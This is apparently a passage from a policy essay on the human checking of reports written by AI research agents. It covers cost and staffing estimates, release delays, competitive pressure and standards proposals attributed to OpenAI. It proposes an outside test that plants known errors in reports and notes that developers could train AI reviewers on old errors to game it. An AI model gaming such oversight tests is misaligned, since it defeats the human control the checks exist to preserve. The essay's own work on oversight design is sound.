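Most results would stay exploratory, which would limit the cost of the checks. Suppose that agents produce 500 reports a month, of which 50 are guiding work and ten are deployment work. If people spend four hours on each guiding report and 60 on each deployment report, the checks would take 800 hours a month, or about five full-time staff. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, that would cost $120,000 a month. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over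 five years in building capacity for independent evaluation (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)).

Qualified people may be harder to find than money. A team with only 100 hours a month could check one deployment result and ten guiding ones, so it would have to rely on far fewer of its agents' results.

The checks would also slow releases, as OpenAI's new requirements already do. Agents can rerun experiments overnight, but they can't speed up the people who have to understand the results, and nobody can test the finished model until its training ends. Delay can be dangerous if it holds back a safety improvement. Letting developers use a method before they count it as evidence avoids some of this delay, but not when the improvement is a new model safer than the one in use.

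A competitor that skips the checks can release its model sooner, and the careful developer may lose customers and influence. OpenAI has cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman propose that such standards start by requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first safeguard would be the ability to monitor a model's behaviour reliably.

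An earlier proposal, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, calls for international standards and describes a plan to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. The standards would include shared measures of progress in automated AI research and human oversight rules that trigger an immediate review, but OpenAI does not intend them as a licensing system, and each government would decide whether to adopt them (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026)). A competitor could therefore ignore them unless its government made them law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI also wants mandatory national safety rules in the United States.

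Common rules could include the test with planted errors. An outside organisation could send every developer the same set of altered reports, much as medical laboratories receive samples with known contents, and publish the detection rates. A company that had skimped on review would probably do badly, and its customers and regulators would know. The organisation would have to keep changing the errors, because developers could train their AI reviewers on old ones.

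Until such rules exist, a careful developer can still adopt the least burdensome requirements on its own. Keeping complete logs and planting errors would hardly delay a release, but a month-long deployment review is much harder to sustain when competitors don't do one.
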